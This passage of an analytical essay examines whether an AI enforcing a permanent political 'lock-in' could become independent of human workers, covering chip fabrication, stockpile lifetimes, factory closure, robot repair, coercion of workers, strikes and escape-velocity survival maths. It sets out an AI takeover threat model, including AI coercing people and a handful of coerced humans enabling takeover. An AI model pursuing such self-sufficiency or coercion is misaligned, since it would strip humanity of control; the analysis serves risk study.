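Lee isn't sure that automating a fab would be so profitable, since machines already do most of the routine work there. Cotra replies that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, so the profit would come from building more fabs. Lee agrees, but suspects that building them is difficult because it depends on experts' unwritten knowledge. The interviewer, Clara Collier, raises a harder problem for the first answer. Companies may have little reason to automate the production of thousands of less valuable parts further up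 the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work.

Some evidence supports each side. Intel has long copied its successful fabs in minute detail, a method it calls "Copy Exactly", because engineers can't always tell which differences will cause defects. ASML's trouble with its machines from the 1990s also supports Lee, because it shows that even a manufacturer can lose knowledge of its own product. But ASML is recovering some of that knowledge by taking old parts apart and testing them, much as Cotra expects AI to do. TSMC's new fab in Arizona reached yields similar to those in Taiwan within about four years of the start of construction, which shows that the knowledge can move. However, TSMC moved it by sending American engineers to Taiwan for training and experienced Taiwanese staff to Arizona, and an AI that had lost its human teachers couldn't do the same.

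Trial and error would also take time. If a full production run takes six months, an AI can complete only 20 consecutive runs in a decade. It could try many variations in each run and test single steps much faster. Better inspection would also help. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection system can reveal problems up to six weeks earlier than electrical tests at the end of the process.

Learning to make chips would take "decades" by Lee's estimate, which is about as long as the AI's existing chips are likely to last. An AI with reliable power could probably finish in time if learning took ten years, but if it took 40, the AI would run out of working chips first unless it had stored spares.

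### How many people keep AI running?

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Lee had given the same figure for a future society in which AI made all the decisions and directed human workers through earpieces. But neither of them had counted, and Lee also said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

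TSMC and ASML together employ about 134,000 people, only a small part of the workforce behind a chip. If the total were 20 million, it would be about 150 times as large. The rest would work for suppliers, power companies, mines, shipping lines and many other businesses.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole system and record what people and machines do at each step. She would then ask how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and track the number over time. Whoever made the count would have to settle several things first:

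- **How much AI to sustain.** Keeping a thousand GPUs running takes fewer people than keeping millions, but not proportionally fewer, because even a small fab needs every kind of specialist.
- **For how long.** Operators of power plants matter within hours, while miners may not matter for years if there are large stocks of metal.
- **Whose work to include.** Most of TSMC's products aren't AI chips, and power stations also supply homes. The workers themselves need farmers and doctors.
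- **What could replace them.** A supplier may look essential only because nobody has yet needed an alternative.

Muldoon and colleagues found that many firms in the AI supply chain treat their suppliers' names as a strategic secret, which also makes the count difficult.

Where the workers are matters as well as how many there are. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee disagrees, because the remaining human tasks are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

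### Living off a stockpile

An enforcer could delay having to make its own chips by stockpiling them while people still made them. Suppose again that it runs 1,000 GPUs, each lasting 14 years on average. That is enough computation for at least 125 human-level minds, based on the comparison with human brains in *AGI and Lock-in*.

The enforcer would use about 71 chips a year. If stored chips never went bad, it would need a stock of 7,100 to last a century or 71,000 to last a thousand years. At about $30,000 per chip, the larger stock would cost $2.1 billion, which a world government could easily afford. If each chip lasted only five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, the enforcer would need two to three times as many.

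Shelf life changes the result drastically. By the earlier formula for stored spares, if chips last L years in use and a fraction s of the stored ones goes bad each year, the number of spares that keeps N chips running for T years is about

N·(e^(s·T) − 1)/(s·L).

This slightly overstates the need, because the first set of chips starts out new.

| Stored chips that go bad each year | Spares for 100 years | Spares for 1,000 years |
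|---|---|---|
| None | 7,100 | 71,000 |
| 0.1% | 7,500 | 123,000 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 160 million |
| 2% | 23,000 | 1.7 trillion |

Storage losses of this size only add to the expense of a stockpile meant to last a century, but they determine whether a 1,000-year stockpile is possible. At a loss of 1% a year, only one stored chip in 22,000 still works after 1,000 years, so the enforcer has to start with a huge surplus. The 160 million chips required would cost nearly $5 trillion.

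Nobody knows which row is right for AI chips, because the H100 has existed only since 2022. Manufacturers have found that simpler chips still work after more than ten years in dry storage, which is encouraging for storage lasting a century but is little evidence about a millennium. Losses would probably also speed up with age as metal corrodes and solder joints weaken. The enforcer could slow this by storing the chips in cold, dry nitrogen, but something would then have to maintain the storage building.

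The enforcer would also need spare boards, fans, power supplies and memory, so it might do better to store complete servers. Storing materials to make chips later would be harder. The light-sensitive coatings used in lithography usually last only about six months to a year, so the enforcer would have to make fresh supplies whenever it restarted production.

A stockpile that lasts a century therefore looks feasible even with fairly poor storage, and it would give machines much longer to learn how to make chips. But a stockpile can't support a lock-in of a million years. Even if only 0.1% of the spares were lost each year, the enforcer would have to start with more spares than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it would eventually have to make its own chips.

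## What machines would have to do to maintain themselves

To make its own chips without people, an enforcer would also need machines to mine the quartz, run the power plants and repair the chip factory. Its AI systems would then be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, able to keep running and copying themselves after every human has died. They would have to fight decay constantly, as living bodies do. Eventually they would also have to find new raw materials and prepare for events such as geomagnetic storms.

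Cotra's definition includes growth, which a lock-in doesn't need. An enforcer could keep the same number of chips and robots forever, but it would have to replace all of them many times. How long the lock-in could last depends on how much of that work the enforcer's machines could do. The limits in this table are rough judgements based on the lifetimes of chips, power equipment and stockpiles described earlier.

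| What the machines can do | Lock-in this could support | What eventually stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair equipment with stored parts | Decades, perhaps a century or two | The parts run out or go bad |
| Make replacement parts in factories that people built | Centuries | The factories' own equipment wears out |
| Make the machines that make the parts | Millions of years | A disaster or design fault that affects everything at once |

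### Can a machine copy itself?

People have long argued that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. Another objection is that a self-copying machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s and 1950s that neither objection holds. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes a machine he imagined, which lives in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape:

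1. It picks up a part and checks whether the tape calls for it. If not, it throws the part back and tries another.
2. It joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate of itself with a blank tape.
3. It copies its own tape onto the blank one.
4. It switches the duplicate on.

The machine follows the instructions on the tape while it builds, but then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself. Von Neumann later proved that self-copying is possible in a more abstract model, a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states.

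This settles the logical question, but the imagined machine is supplied with finished parts. Von Neumann knew that choosing parts that were already complex could make the problem trivial. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. A repair robot with a warehouse full of human-made servers similarly relies on finished parts.

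Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a NASA team's design for a factory on the Moon, intended to make its own parts from lunar soil. It would start as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would mine the soil, a chemical plant would separate its elements, and workshops would turn them into parts for other robots to assemble. The seed would use about 1.7 megawatts and produce its own weight in new machinery each year. These figures were crude estimates, and nobody has built the factory.

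### Closure

An industrial system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make without outside supply. Freitas and Zachary note that a system also needs enough energy and the information to control the work. It must make enough of each part, and make it fast enough, because a factory that can make pumps will still run down if its pumps wear out faster than it makes new ones.

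Closure is hard to complete because every machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has N kinds of part, and making each one requires x new kinds on average. Those new parts need further parts in turn, so the total is

N + x·N + x²·N + … = N/(1−x).

If a factory starts with 10,000 kinds of part and x is 0.5, it ends up with 20,000. If x is 0.9, it needs 100,000, and if x is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. The world economy shows that the list can end, because existing industry makes all the machines it uses, but it does so with millions of workers. As in 1981, nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

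The last few percent of closure also require the most raw material. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. A factory that used the 84 elements found in US industry would need 2,984 kilograms, and one designed around 18 common elements would need 45. Both could reach 90% closure with no more than 14 kilograms. An enforcer on Earth would need to process less material, because it could use rich ores and the scrap metal of a whole civilisation. It could also design its robots around common metals, though its chips would still need dozens of elements.

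### Why 95% closure is not enough

Early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90% to 96% closure was achievable. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts" because a factory needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Suppose an enforcer has a stock of human-made parts that would last 100 years if its machines made none themselves. If the machines make 95% of the replacement parts they need (a closure of 95%), they use up the stock a twentieth as fast, so it lasts 2,000 years. At 99% closure, it lasts 10,000 years. In general, a closure of c makes the stock last 1/(1−c) times as long, so it always runs out eventually unless c is exactly 1.

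Even these figures assume that parts never deteriorate in storage. If 1% of the stored parts go bad each year, the stock lasts 69 years without local production, about 300 years at 95% closure and about 920 years at 99.99%. When the stock runs out, production may stop altogether and the replacement ratio may drop to zero. The factory could still make almost every part, but a robot with only 95% of its parts usually doesn't work.

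Later plans for lunar industry begin with this dependence and aim to end it. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would be advanced, but because of weight limits, they could not copy themselves. They would build a cruder second generation, and later generations would become steadily more capable. Early generations would import complete electronics from Earth. Later ones would make their own circuit boards but import the chips, then build lithography machines, and finally make chips and everything else.

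Metzger and colleagues called their assessment very rough, and they left out the cost of developing the technology. They expected that after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a more recent plan that still relies on processors and precision motor parts imported from Earth.

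Importing chips is a sensible compromise for a lunar mine, because chips weigh little and Earth can keep sending them. An AI enforcer runs on chips but would have no outside supplier, so it would have to make its own, which these plans leave until last.

### Robots in the data centre

Repairing computers with stored parts is much easier than making the parts, and it may take little labour. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a one-megawatt data centre in space that robots maintain. In the model, the data centre needs about 400 standard operations a year, which take 560 to 700 robot-hours. One robot could do this work in at most 8% of the year.

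More than four fifths of those operations are planned replacements, many of them to keep up with better technology. An enforcer that had frozen its technology could skip many of these, but would still have about 70 other repairs and replacements to make each year. In the model, the site also needs 5.3 to 9 tonnes of supplies a year. These results depend on assumed failure rates and on hardware built as about 200 cartridges that robots can swap. A site on Earth would have different problems, such as dust and leaking water. Still, the results suggest that supplying the parts would be a bigger job than fitting them.

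Google already relies mostly on a neural network to find the broken part in a failed machine. But Wen and colleagues trained it on records of technicians' past repairs and on faults that experts had labelled. For a new type of machine, gathering enough data can take over a year, although knowledge from older types shortens the wait. An enforcer that never changed its hardware would avoid this delay, but its machines might eventually fail in ways that no technician had recorded.

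Robots are less advanced at physical repair. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe Microsoft prototypes that service optical transceivers, the plugs that connect fibre cables to network equipment. One robot gently pushes surrounding cables aside, pulls out a transceiver and plugs it back in, which often fixes a bad connection. Another cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable. It inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, but needs human help if it can't get them clean. The robots didn't lay new cables, and Hong and colleagues thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was "many years away".

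*Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Meta is testing robots in working data centres, where their jobs include swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware. Two of them have worked on cables at an Iowa site since June 2025. The technology site tbreak reports that the robots are still slower than technicians, struggle with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors for them. One worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of some workloads.

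Companies can make the job easier by redesigning data centres. In September 2025, SoftBank announced a server rack without cables, so that a robot can install a server by pushing it into place (SoftBank News, 2025). Robots can also make a stock of parts last longer. Amazon has used them to process old data-centre hardware, which extended its useful life by one to two years, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026).

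A purpose-built site where robots handle all the common repairs therefore looks achievable within a few years. It would still need its rare repairs done and its warehouse refilled.

### Robots for everything else

Outside data centres, an enforcer would need robots that can handle a much wider range of objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a general-purpose machine in a real factory, but if a repair had 20 steps and the robot had a 96% chance of getting each one right, it would finish without a mistake only 44% of the time.

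Retries could make up for much of this. Turyshev's model requires that the site's robots fail at no more than one operation in 1,000, and ideally no more than one in 10,000, after they have retried, changed tools or sent another robot. If a robot succeeds 96% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will fail three times in a row about once in 15,600 operations. But a robot that misjudges a bolt's position may misjudge it again, and a dropped part can damage other equipment.

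General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. This result is encouraging for an enforcer because language models can also read manuals and reason about unfamiliar machines. But a simulation can't show whether a real robot's hands would survive the work.

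### How long robots last

In a conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee names durability as one of the two main obstacles to self-sufficient AI (Cotra and Lee). He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repair after a few days. His figures for the robot describe a type of machine and are not measurements.

Robot makers have published little about how long humanoids last. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked at a BMW factory for more than 1,250 hours (about 52 days of continuous operation) over about 11 months, and that the forearm failed most often. Ordinary factory arms bolted to the floor last much longer, commonly 10 to 15 years, but they need fresh grease every few years and new backup batteries more often.

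Humanoid robots have many small joints, often with compact gears that makers rate for roughly 7,000 to 10,000 hours at full load. A tenth of the gears typically fail within that time, which is about a year of continuous work. A robot with 20 such gears would have a 12% chance of getting through the year without a gear failure. The gears would last considerably longer under lighter loads, and robots could routinely replace each other's gears.

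Robots can maintain themselves only if each one works more hours between breakdowns than other robots need to repair it. The repair time has to include making the parts and maintaining the machines that make them. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 168 hours of work, or one week, and a repair takes 20 robot-hours. The fleet then spends 12% of its working time repairing itself. If making the parts takes another 180 robot-hours, each week of work requires 200 hours of repair, and robots break down faster than the fleet can repair them.

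Lee suggests that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep operating even if they broke down every week, because it could constantly repair or replace them. But this depends on how many hours each repair takes, which a small fleet doesn't reduce. A small fleet might even do worse, because it would need the same variety of factories to supply far fewer robots.

There is little public evidence of robots doing major repairs on other robots. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid that changes its own battery. Hong and colleagues favour many small robots built from common modules over one large humanoid, partly because they are easier to repair. Modular robots would also suit an AI enforcing a lock-in, because they could replace a broken arm without being able to repair it.

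### Mines, factories and building sites

Some factories already run without people for weeks. Freitas and Zachary describe a plan by the Japanese company Fanuc for a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by about 100 people. Fanuc has since run production there unattended for up to 30 days at a time. In 2024, Xiaomi opened a factory in Beijing that can assemble ten million phones a year with hardly any production workers. Both companies still rely on engineers to maintain the equipment and on suppliers for many parts.

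Mining is also partly automated. In May 2025, a coal mine at Yimin in Inner Mongolia put 100 driverless electric trucks into service, and Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains in Australia for years. People still service these trucks and trains. Refineries and smelters largely control their own temperatures and flows, but people replace their worn linings, valves and pumps.

Robots need motors, and most compact motors contain magnets made with rare-earth metals. China makes around 90% of these magnets. An enforcer without them could use heavier motors that need only copper, iron and insulation. Chips have no such simple substitute. Making them takes the longest supply chain and the most unwritten know-how, so it would probably be one of the last jobs machines took over completely.

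Each construction robot still does only a narrow range of tasks. RoboticsTomorrow reports that a robot from the toolmaker DeWalt drilled holes in floors during ten phases of data-centre construction. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) describes such drilling robots as faster and more precise. The power company AES has a robot that lifts solar panels into place alongside a human crew. No team of robots is publicly known to have built a whole power plant, with its foundations, cables and transformers, by itself.

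The evidence is therefore strongest for repetitive work in places that people have prepared. Lee's examples of jobs that still need people include climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables. A regime could redesign some of this infrastructure for robots, as SoftBank has done with its rack, but only while people were still there to help.

### Faults that nobody planned for

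Today's automated systems pass unusual faults to people, as Google's does with servers that repeated repairs don't fix. Turyshev notes that people can adapt tools to damaged connections and diagnose failures the designers didn't anticipate. The model's main case starts without a crew, but under some cost assumptions, occasional human visits become worthwhile at tens of megawatts and permanent staff at several hundred megawatts or more.

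A small data centre would rarely have such faults. If it needed 70 repairs a year and its robots failed at one in 10,000, it would have an unsolved case about every 143 years, and it could often abandon the broken equipment. But if a whole industrial economy needed 100 million repairs a year, the same success rate would leave 10,000 unsolved cases every year, some of them in factories that had no substitute.

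An enforcer would therefore need AI that can improvise. The AI would have to form a theory of what caused the fault, make a new tool if necessary, and try a repair without causing worse damage. AI agents can already do much of the reasoning for software faults, but nobody has yet shown that they can do this reliably across many kinds of physical equipment.

### How soon could machines manage it?

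Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of one within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are held back mainly by their software or also by their hardware. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars, and expects AI to improve quickly. She also expects that AI companies and their suppliers will automate as soon as they can, and that regulation and habit will delay them by no more than a couple of years. Lee thinks robots' hands, batteries and joints aren't good enough either. Simple delivery robots have spread much more slowly than he expected, even though their hardware seemed to work.

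They also disagree about scale. Lee estimates that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production annually, they would have made about ten million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after nearly 17, which fits Lee's estimate quite well. Cotra's date is plausible if today's humanoids count as the start of the trend and roughly ten million robots, helped by specialised machines, are enough.

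Lee doubts that humanoids will replace most workers even then. A cheaper specialised robot can often do 90% of a job if a person brings it the parts, so companies may have little reason to automate the rest. This is a good argument about ordinary businesses, but it applies less to a regime that wants to stop depending on its workers, which might pay a great deal to automate the last 10%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a much faster change. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, he predicts that superintelligent AI will convert car factories to robot production and create a robot economy within months. He thinks superintelligences could control today's best robots directly or coach unskilled workers by phone. Countries and companies would be under great pressure to build such an economy first because of the economic and military advantages.

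In November 2026, his group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast is about AI's cognitive abilities, and factories would still take time to build. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944, despite wartime urgency and plenty of skilled workers. Better planning could shorten this a lot, but a robot economy would need many kinds of factory, including some that still take years to build today.

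*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives one of the slower estimates. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need, from self-repair to resource acquisition, and concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. This is weak evidence because the difficulty ratings came from language models of the time. The paper's finding that human help could speed up the process considerably is more useful, because a regime could prepare for independence while its workers were still cooperating.

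Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. She wants to track robot hands, the number of humanoids and general-purpose robotics, and he would add cost and ease of repair. The Mercedes-Benz trial supports Cotra's view that robot minds are improving quickly. Lee's doubts about durability remain largely unanswered, so ten years seems optimistic for a complete machine economy. Fifty years seems too long if AI research keeps accelerating.

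### Microscopic and biological machines

Machines might also become self-sufficient without millions of large robots. Cotra suggests that AI could eventually run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen to copy themselves within hours. A superintelligent AI might invent them by directing people and robots in a laboratory. She doesn't think anyone can confidently rule out this happening within ten years. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades.

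Bacteria show that a very small machine can make all of its own parts. Some need only sugar, water and a few salts to do it, and can divide in under an hour. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes produced working viruses. But those viruses can copy themselves only inside a living cell, and no one has built a bacterium from raw chemicals, let alone one that could run an AI.

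Tiny self-copying machines could evolve until they no longer enforced the lock-in. A typical bacterium makes roughly one copying error per thousand divisions. If a line of machines divided once a day at that error rate, it would collect about 365,000 errors in a million years. Machines whose errors made them copy faster would outnumber the others, whether or not they still enforced anything. Designers could add much stronger error correction, but they would have to make sure that no machine could gain an advantage by losing it.

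### A test of self-maintenance

Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable. A sealed site could settle the question. The operators would fill a site with computers, robots, a power supply, workshops and spare parts, then lock the doors and run it for years. They could proceed as follows:

1. Record everything that enters, including parts, fuel, water, software updates and advice. An hour of remote control by an engineer counts as outside help.
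2. Measure how much computing the site still delivers, how many robots work and how fast the stores shrink.
3. Cause some faults on purpose, including the loss of several repair robots at once, without telling the site's AI in advance.
4. Reduce the deliveries each year, starting with finished parts, and see what the site can make from raw materials.

The test would have to run long enough for parts to wear out. Five years would be enough for many pump seals and robot joints, but chips and transformers last much longer, so the operators should include old equipment that is close to failure. They would also need many repairs to measure reliability. To show with 95% confidence that the robots fail at fewer than one repair in 1,000, a site must complete about 3,000 repairs without a failure. At 70 repairs per megawatt per year, a 10-megawatt site would take a little over four years. Showing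 a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take one such site 43 years, or ten sites a little over four.

A sealed test can also reveal problems that no one thought to measure. In 1991, eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass-covered ecosystem in Arizona, for two years. The oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14% in 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming the oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. The cause was hard to find because the building's concrete absorbed that carbon dioxide.

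Project Natick's sealed servers ran for two years without repairs, but they had no robots and drew power from shore. An orbital data centre like the one Turyshev describes would come closer to a test of self-maintenance, because someone has to weigh every part before a rocket delivers it. But it would test only repair with supplied parts. To show that a lock-in could last for millions of years, a sealed site would need its own mines and chip factory, and after its original machines wore out, it would have to keep working with ones it had built.

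## Dependence on human labour, and what happens when enforcement decays

An AI enforcer could start to rule long before any sealed site passed such a test. People would still mine its quartz, repair its power lines and service its chip factories, and the lock-in would last only while enough of them kept working.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence, points out that states have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. AI could probably replace police and officials sooner than electricians, so maintenance workers might be the last people with any power over an AI enforcer.

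### How many workers, and how replaceable

Cotra and Lee discuss several milestones on AI's path to self-sufficiency. Cotra asks whether an AI population needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, and whether they must be experts or can just follow an AI's instructions. She says that once the number falls from today's estimated tens of millions to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make an AI takeover possible.

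The skill of the workers an enforcer needs matters as much as their number. If it needs 1,000 unskilled workers, it has to find only one in every eight million people. If some refuse, it can recruit or seize others and talk them through the work. If it needs 1,000 experienced lithography engineers, it has far fewer people to choose from and might take years to train more.

Lee expects AI could run a society of willing, AI-directed workers a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He objects that the remaining tasks are too scattered for a few thousand people to do. This objection is strongest for an enforcer that still makes new chips. An enforcer relying on a stockpile would need workers only at its data centres and power plants, so a few thousand might keep it going for decades.

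Human maintenance workers have the advantage that they produce their own replacements without a factory. But over a million years, the enforcer would have to train about 40,000 generations and win or force the obedience of each one. A lock-in that relied on people would therefore still be vulnerable to the changes of mind that AI was supposed to eliminate.

In another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades dependence by how much an industry would produce if its human workers stopped. At "adequacy", machines alone can produce at least something. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise without people. So far, she writes, every major industry would produce nothing without people, since tractors, for example, don't farm by themselves.

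A lock-in would survive the loss of human labour only if the remaining production could replace parts as fast as they wore out. Suppose a strike cuts an enforcer's production of spare parts by 60%. If it had been making three times as many as it needed, it would still make 20% more than it needs, but if it had been making just enough, its fleet would start to shrink.

### Strikes and coercion

Iran's oil workers showed how much a small group can do. According to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, the oil industry employed about 2.3% of Iran's 3.54 million workers in 1978, or roughly 81,000 people, and 4.5% if subcontractors' staff are included. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions that states living on oil revenue depend less on their citizens. Iran's monarchy had such revenue, but that made it highly dependent on the few citizens who produced the oil.

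*Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) describes how a general strike cut Iran's oil production from just under six million barrels a day on 2 December 1978 to well below one million two weeks later. Every million barrels that went unsold cost the state about $12.5 million, and the army ran short of fuel. By early January, domestic winter demand was almost four times production. An insurrection overthrew the monarchy in February. Mass demonstrations had begun a year earlier, so the strikes weren't the only cause, but Jafari makes a good case that they were decisive.

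The government had tried coercion, and at first it worked. Soldiers occupied the oil installations in early November, most strikers were back by 19 November, and output recovered. Meanwhile, the workers were building stronger strike committees. When the strikes resumed in December, soldiers forced crews at two oil fields to work at bayonet point. Those fields kept producing about 1.25 million barrels a day until their crews joined the strike around mid-month. Elsewhere, more than 6,000 workers quit after officials threatened to dismiss strikers.

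Events at the Abadan refinery show why it is hard to run a complex plant by force. On 16 December, some of the refinery's unit operators returned to work, but their unit needed maintenance and the maintenance workers were still on strike, so production stopped. Officers then led soldiers into the main workshop, where the workers switched on their machines but did no work. In Tehran, officials brought in 500 replacements, mostly retired staff, who restarted a unit that made 17,000 barrels a day, less than 2% of the country's winter demand.

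AI would be much better at coercion than those soldiers. It could tell whether a mechanic was really repairing a pump, and its robot guards wouldn't desert. Even with human guards, some regimes have kept people working under coercion for years. In August 1944, about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war made up more than a quarter of Nazi Germany's workforce. Germany had brought most of them there by force, and most kept working until the Allied armies arrived. The Soviet secret police also got skilled work from prisoners. Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful bomber while under arrest.

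Coercion could support an AI-enforced lock-in for decades. Sabotage would remain a problem, especially in a chip factory, where a little contamination can spoil weeks of work and look like an ordinary fault.

A strike's success also depends on what else the regime lacks. In March 1920, a far-right military unit overthrew the German government in Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. According to the online archive German History in Documents and Images, more than 12 million workers went on strike, the central bank refused to pay the new rulers, and officials refused to carry out their orders. The coup collapsed within four days. *Morgan Philips Price on Workers Councils and the Kapp Putsch*, from the same archive, records that some strikes continued in industrial areas after the elected government returned, and that this government used troops to suppress them. An AI enforcer would resemble the elected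 government more than the coup's leaders, because it would have its own officials, bankers and soldiers.

Workers have the most bargaining power when the enforcer needs every group. Suppose it relies on ten specialised groups, and each has a 10% chance per year of starting a strike that guards can't break. If strikes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 65%. If any one group could do the work of all ten, every group would have to strike at once, and the chance would fall to one in ten billion. Strikes aren't independent, which makes a joint strike more likely than that. Iran's strikes spread from refineries to oil fields, ports and schools within days.

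Striking chip-makers would run out of food and money long before the enforcer ran out of spare chips, so they would need help from workers whose absence would affect it sooner, such as those at power plants.

### When people can no longer do harm by stopping work

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that people couldn't seriously harm a dominant institution by inaction. That is correct if AI does every essential task, including the rare repairs. If people still do even one of these tasks, a strike can have the effect it had at Abadan, where operators were willing to work but nobody would maintain their unit.

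In a more speculative passage, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might not need loyal AI for everything, because it could rely on many redundant services that were unlikely to fail at the same time. This is reasonable for machines with independent faults, but much less so for services that depend on people, because a general strike would stop them all at once.

As robots took over more tasks, the remaining workers would lose bargaining power. They would do best to strike early, but both they and the regime might be unsure how far automation had advanced. The regime could therefore provoke a strike while it still needed the workers, or the workers could wait too long and strike when it no longer needed them.

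### Lock-in escape velocity

Lock-in escape velocity is the best reply to the objection that machines wear out. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years. It uses that time to become secure for another 20 years, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on, so it never needs a machine that lasts a million years. The government could begin with human workers, rely on stored parts for a while, and build fully automated factories later.

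*AGI and Lock-in* contains an earlier version of this idea and explains why it makes a lock-in easier to begin. At the start, the rulers don't have to commit all the resources that stability requires, have all the technology, or even know exactly which values they want to preserve. They might want some stability just to get through their own lifetimes, because AI could compress many wars and power shifts into a few years. Once they had set up central enforcement and a system for vetting AI, further stability might take little extra effort.

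If each period is twice as long as the one before, n periods last

10·(2^n − 1) years,

so 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years. With a 95% chance of success in each, the regime has a 0.95^17 chance of getting through all of them, or about 42%. Without the doubling, a regime with a 95% chance of surviving each decade would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even 1,000 years.

But because each period is twice as long as the last, a constant 95% chance of survival requires the yearly risk to halve each time, from about 0.5% in the first decade to about 0.08 fatal events per million years in the 17th period. Ord estimates the risk to humans from natural disasters alone at about one fatal event per million years. A regime that faced at least that much risk could not have a 95% chance of surviving any period longer than about 51,000 years, so the pattern would fail after 13 periods, or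 82,000 years in total.

Even a steady 95% chance of surviving each period isn't enough for permanence, because the chance of surviving n periods, 0.95^n, approaches zero as n grows. To have any chance of lasting forever, a regime must reduce its chance of failure in each period fast enough that the chances add up to a finite number. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves each period, the sum is 10%, and the regime has about a 90% chance of never failing. If it is 5% divided by the period number (5%, 2.5%, 1.67% and so on), it also approaches zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the regime eventually fails.

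| Chance of failure in each period | Survives 17 periods (1.3 million years) | Survives 37 periods (1.4 trillion years) | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Always 1% | 84% | 69% | 0% |
| 20% in the first three periods, then 1% | 44% | 36% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the period | 84% | 81% | 0% |
| 5%, halving each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last two rows are nearly the same over a million years, although they differ completely in the long run. For a lock-in of that length, whether the regime could last forever matters less than its total risk of failure in the first 17 periods. It has even odds of surviving them if its chance of failure averages about 4% per period.

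The third row is probably the most realistic pattern, because the regime would depend most on human workers and human-made parts during the first three periods, which total 70 years. In that case, most of the danger comes within one human lifetime.

These calculations treat the periods as independent, but what happens in one affects the next. This helps the regime against political threats, because if it destroys its rivals in the first decade, it doesn't have to destroy them again in the second. But its hardware keeps wearing out. A chip that lasts 20 years has used up half its life after ten, whether or not anyone has learned to make another. A regime that wasted its first three periods would begin the fourth with worn-out machines, and by the end of that period, 150 years after the start, a stockpile meant to last a century would be gone. The regime would have to learn to make its own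 chips before then.

The regime would also have to keep improving its technology for several more periods to reduce its yearly risk of failure. If it froze progress early to protect its values, it would be stuck with whatever failure rate it had reached.

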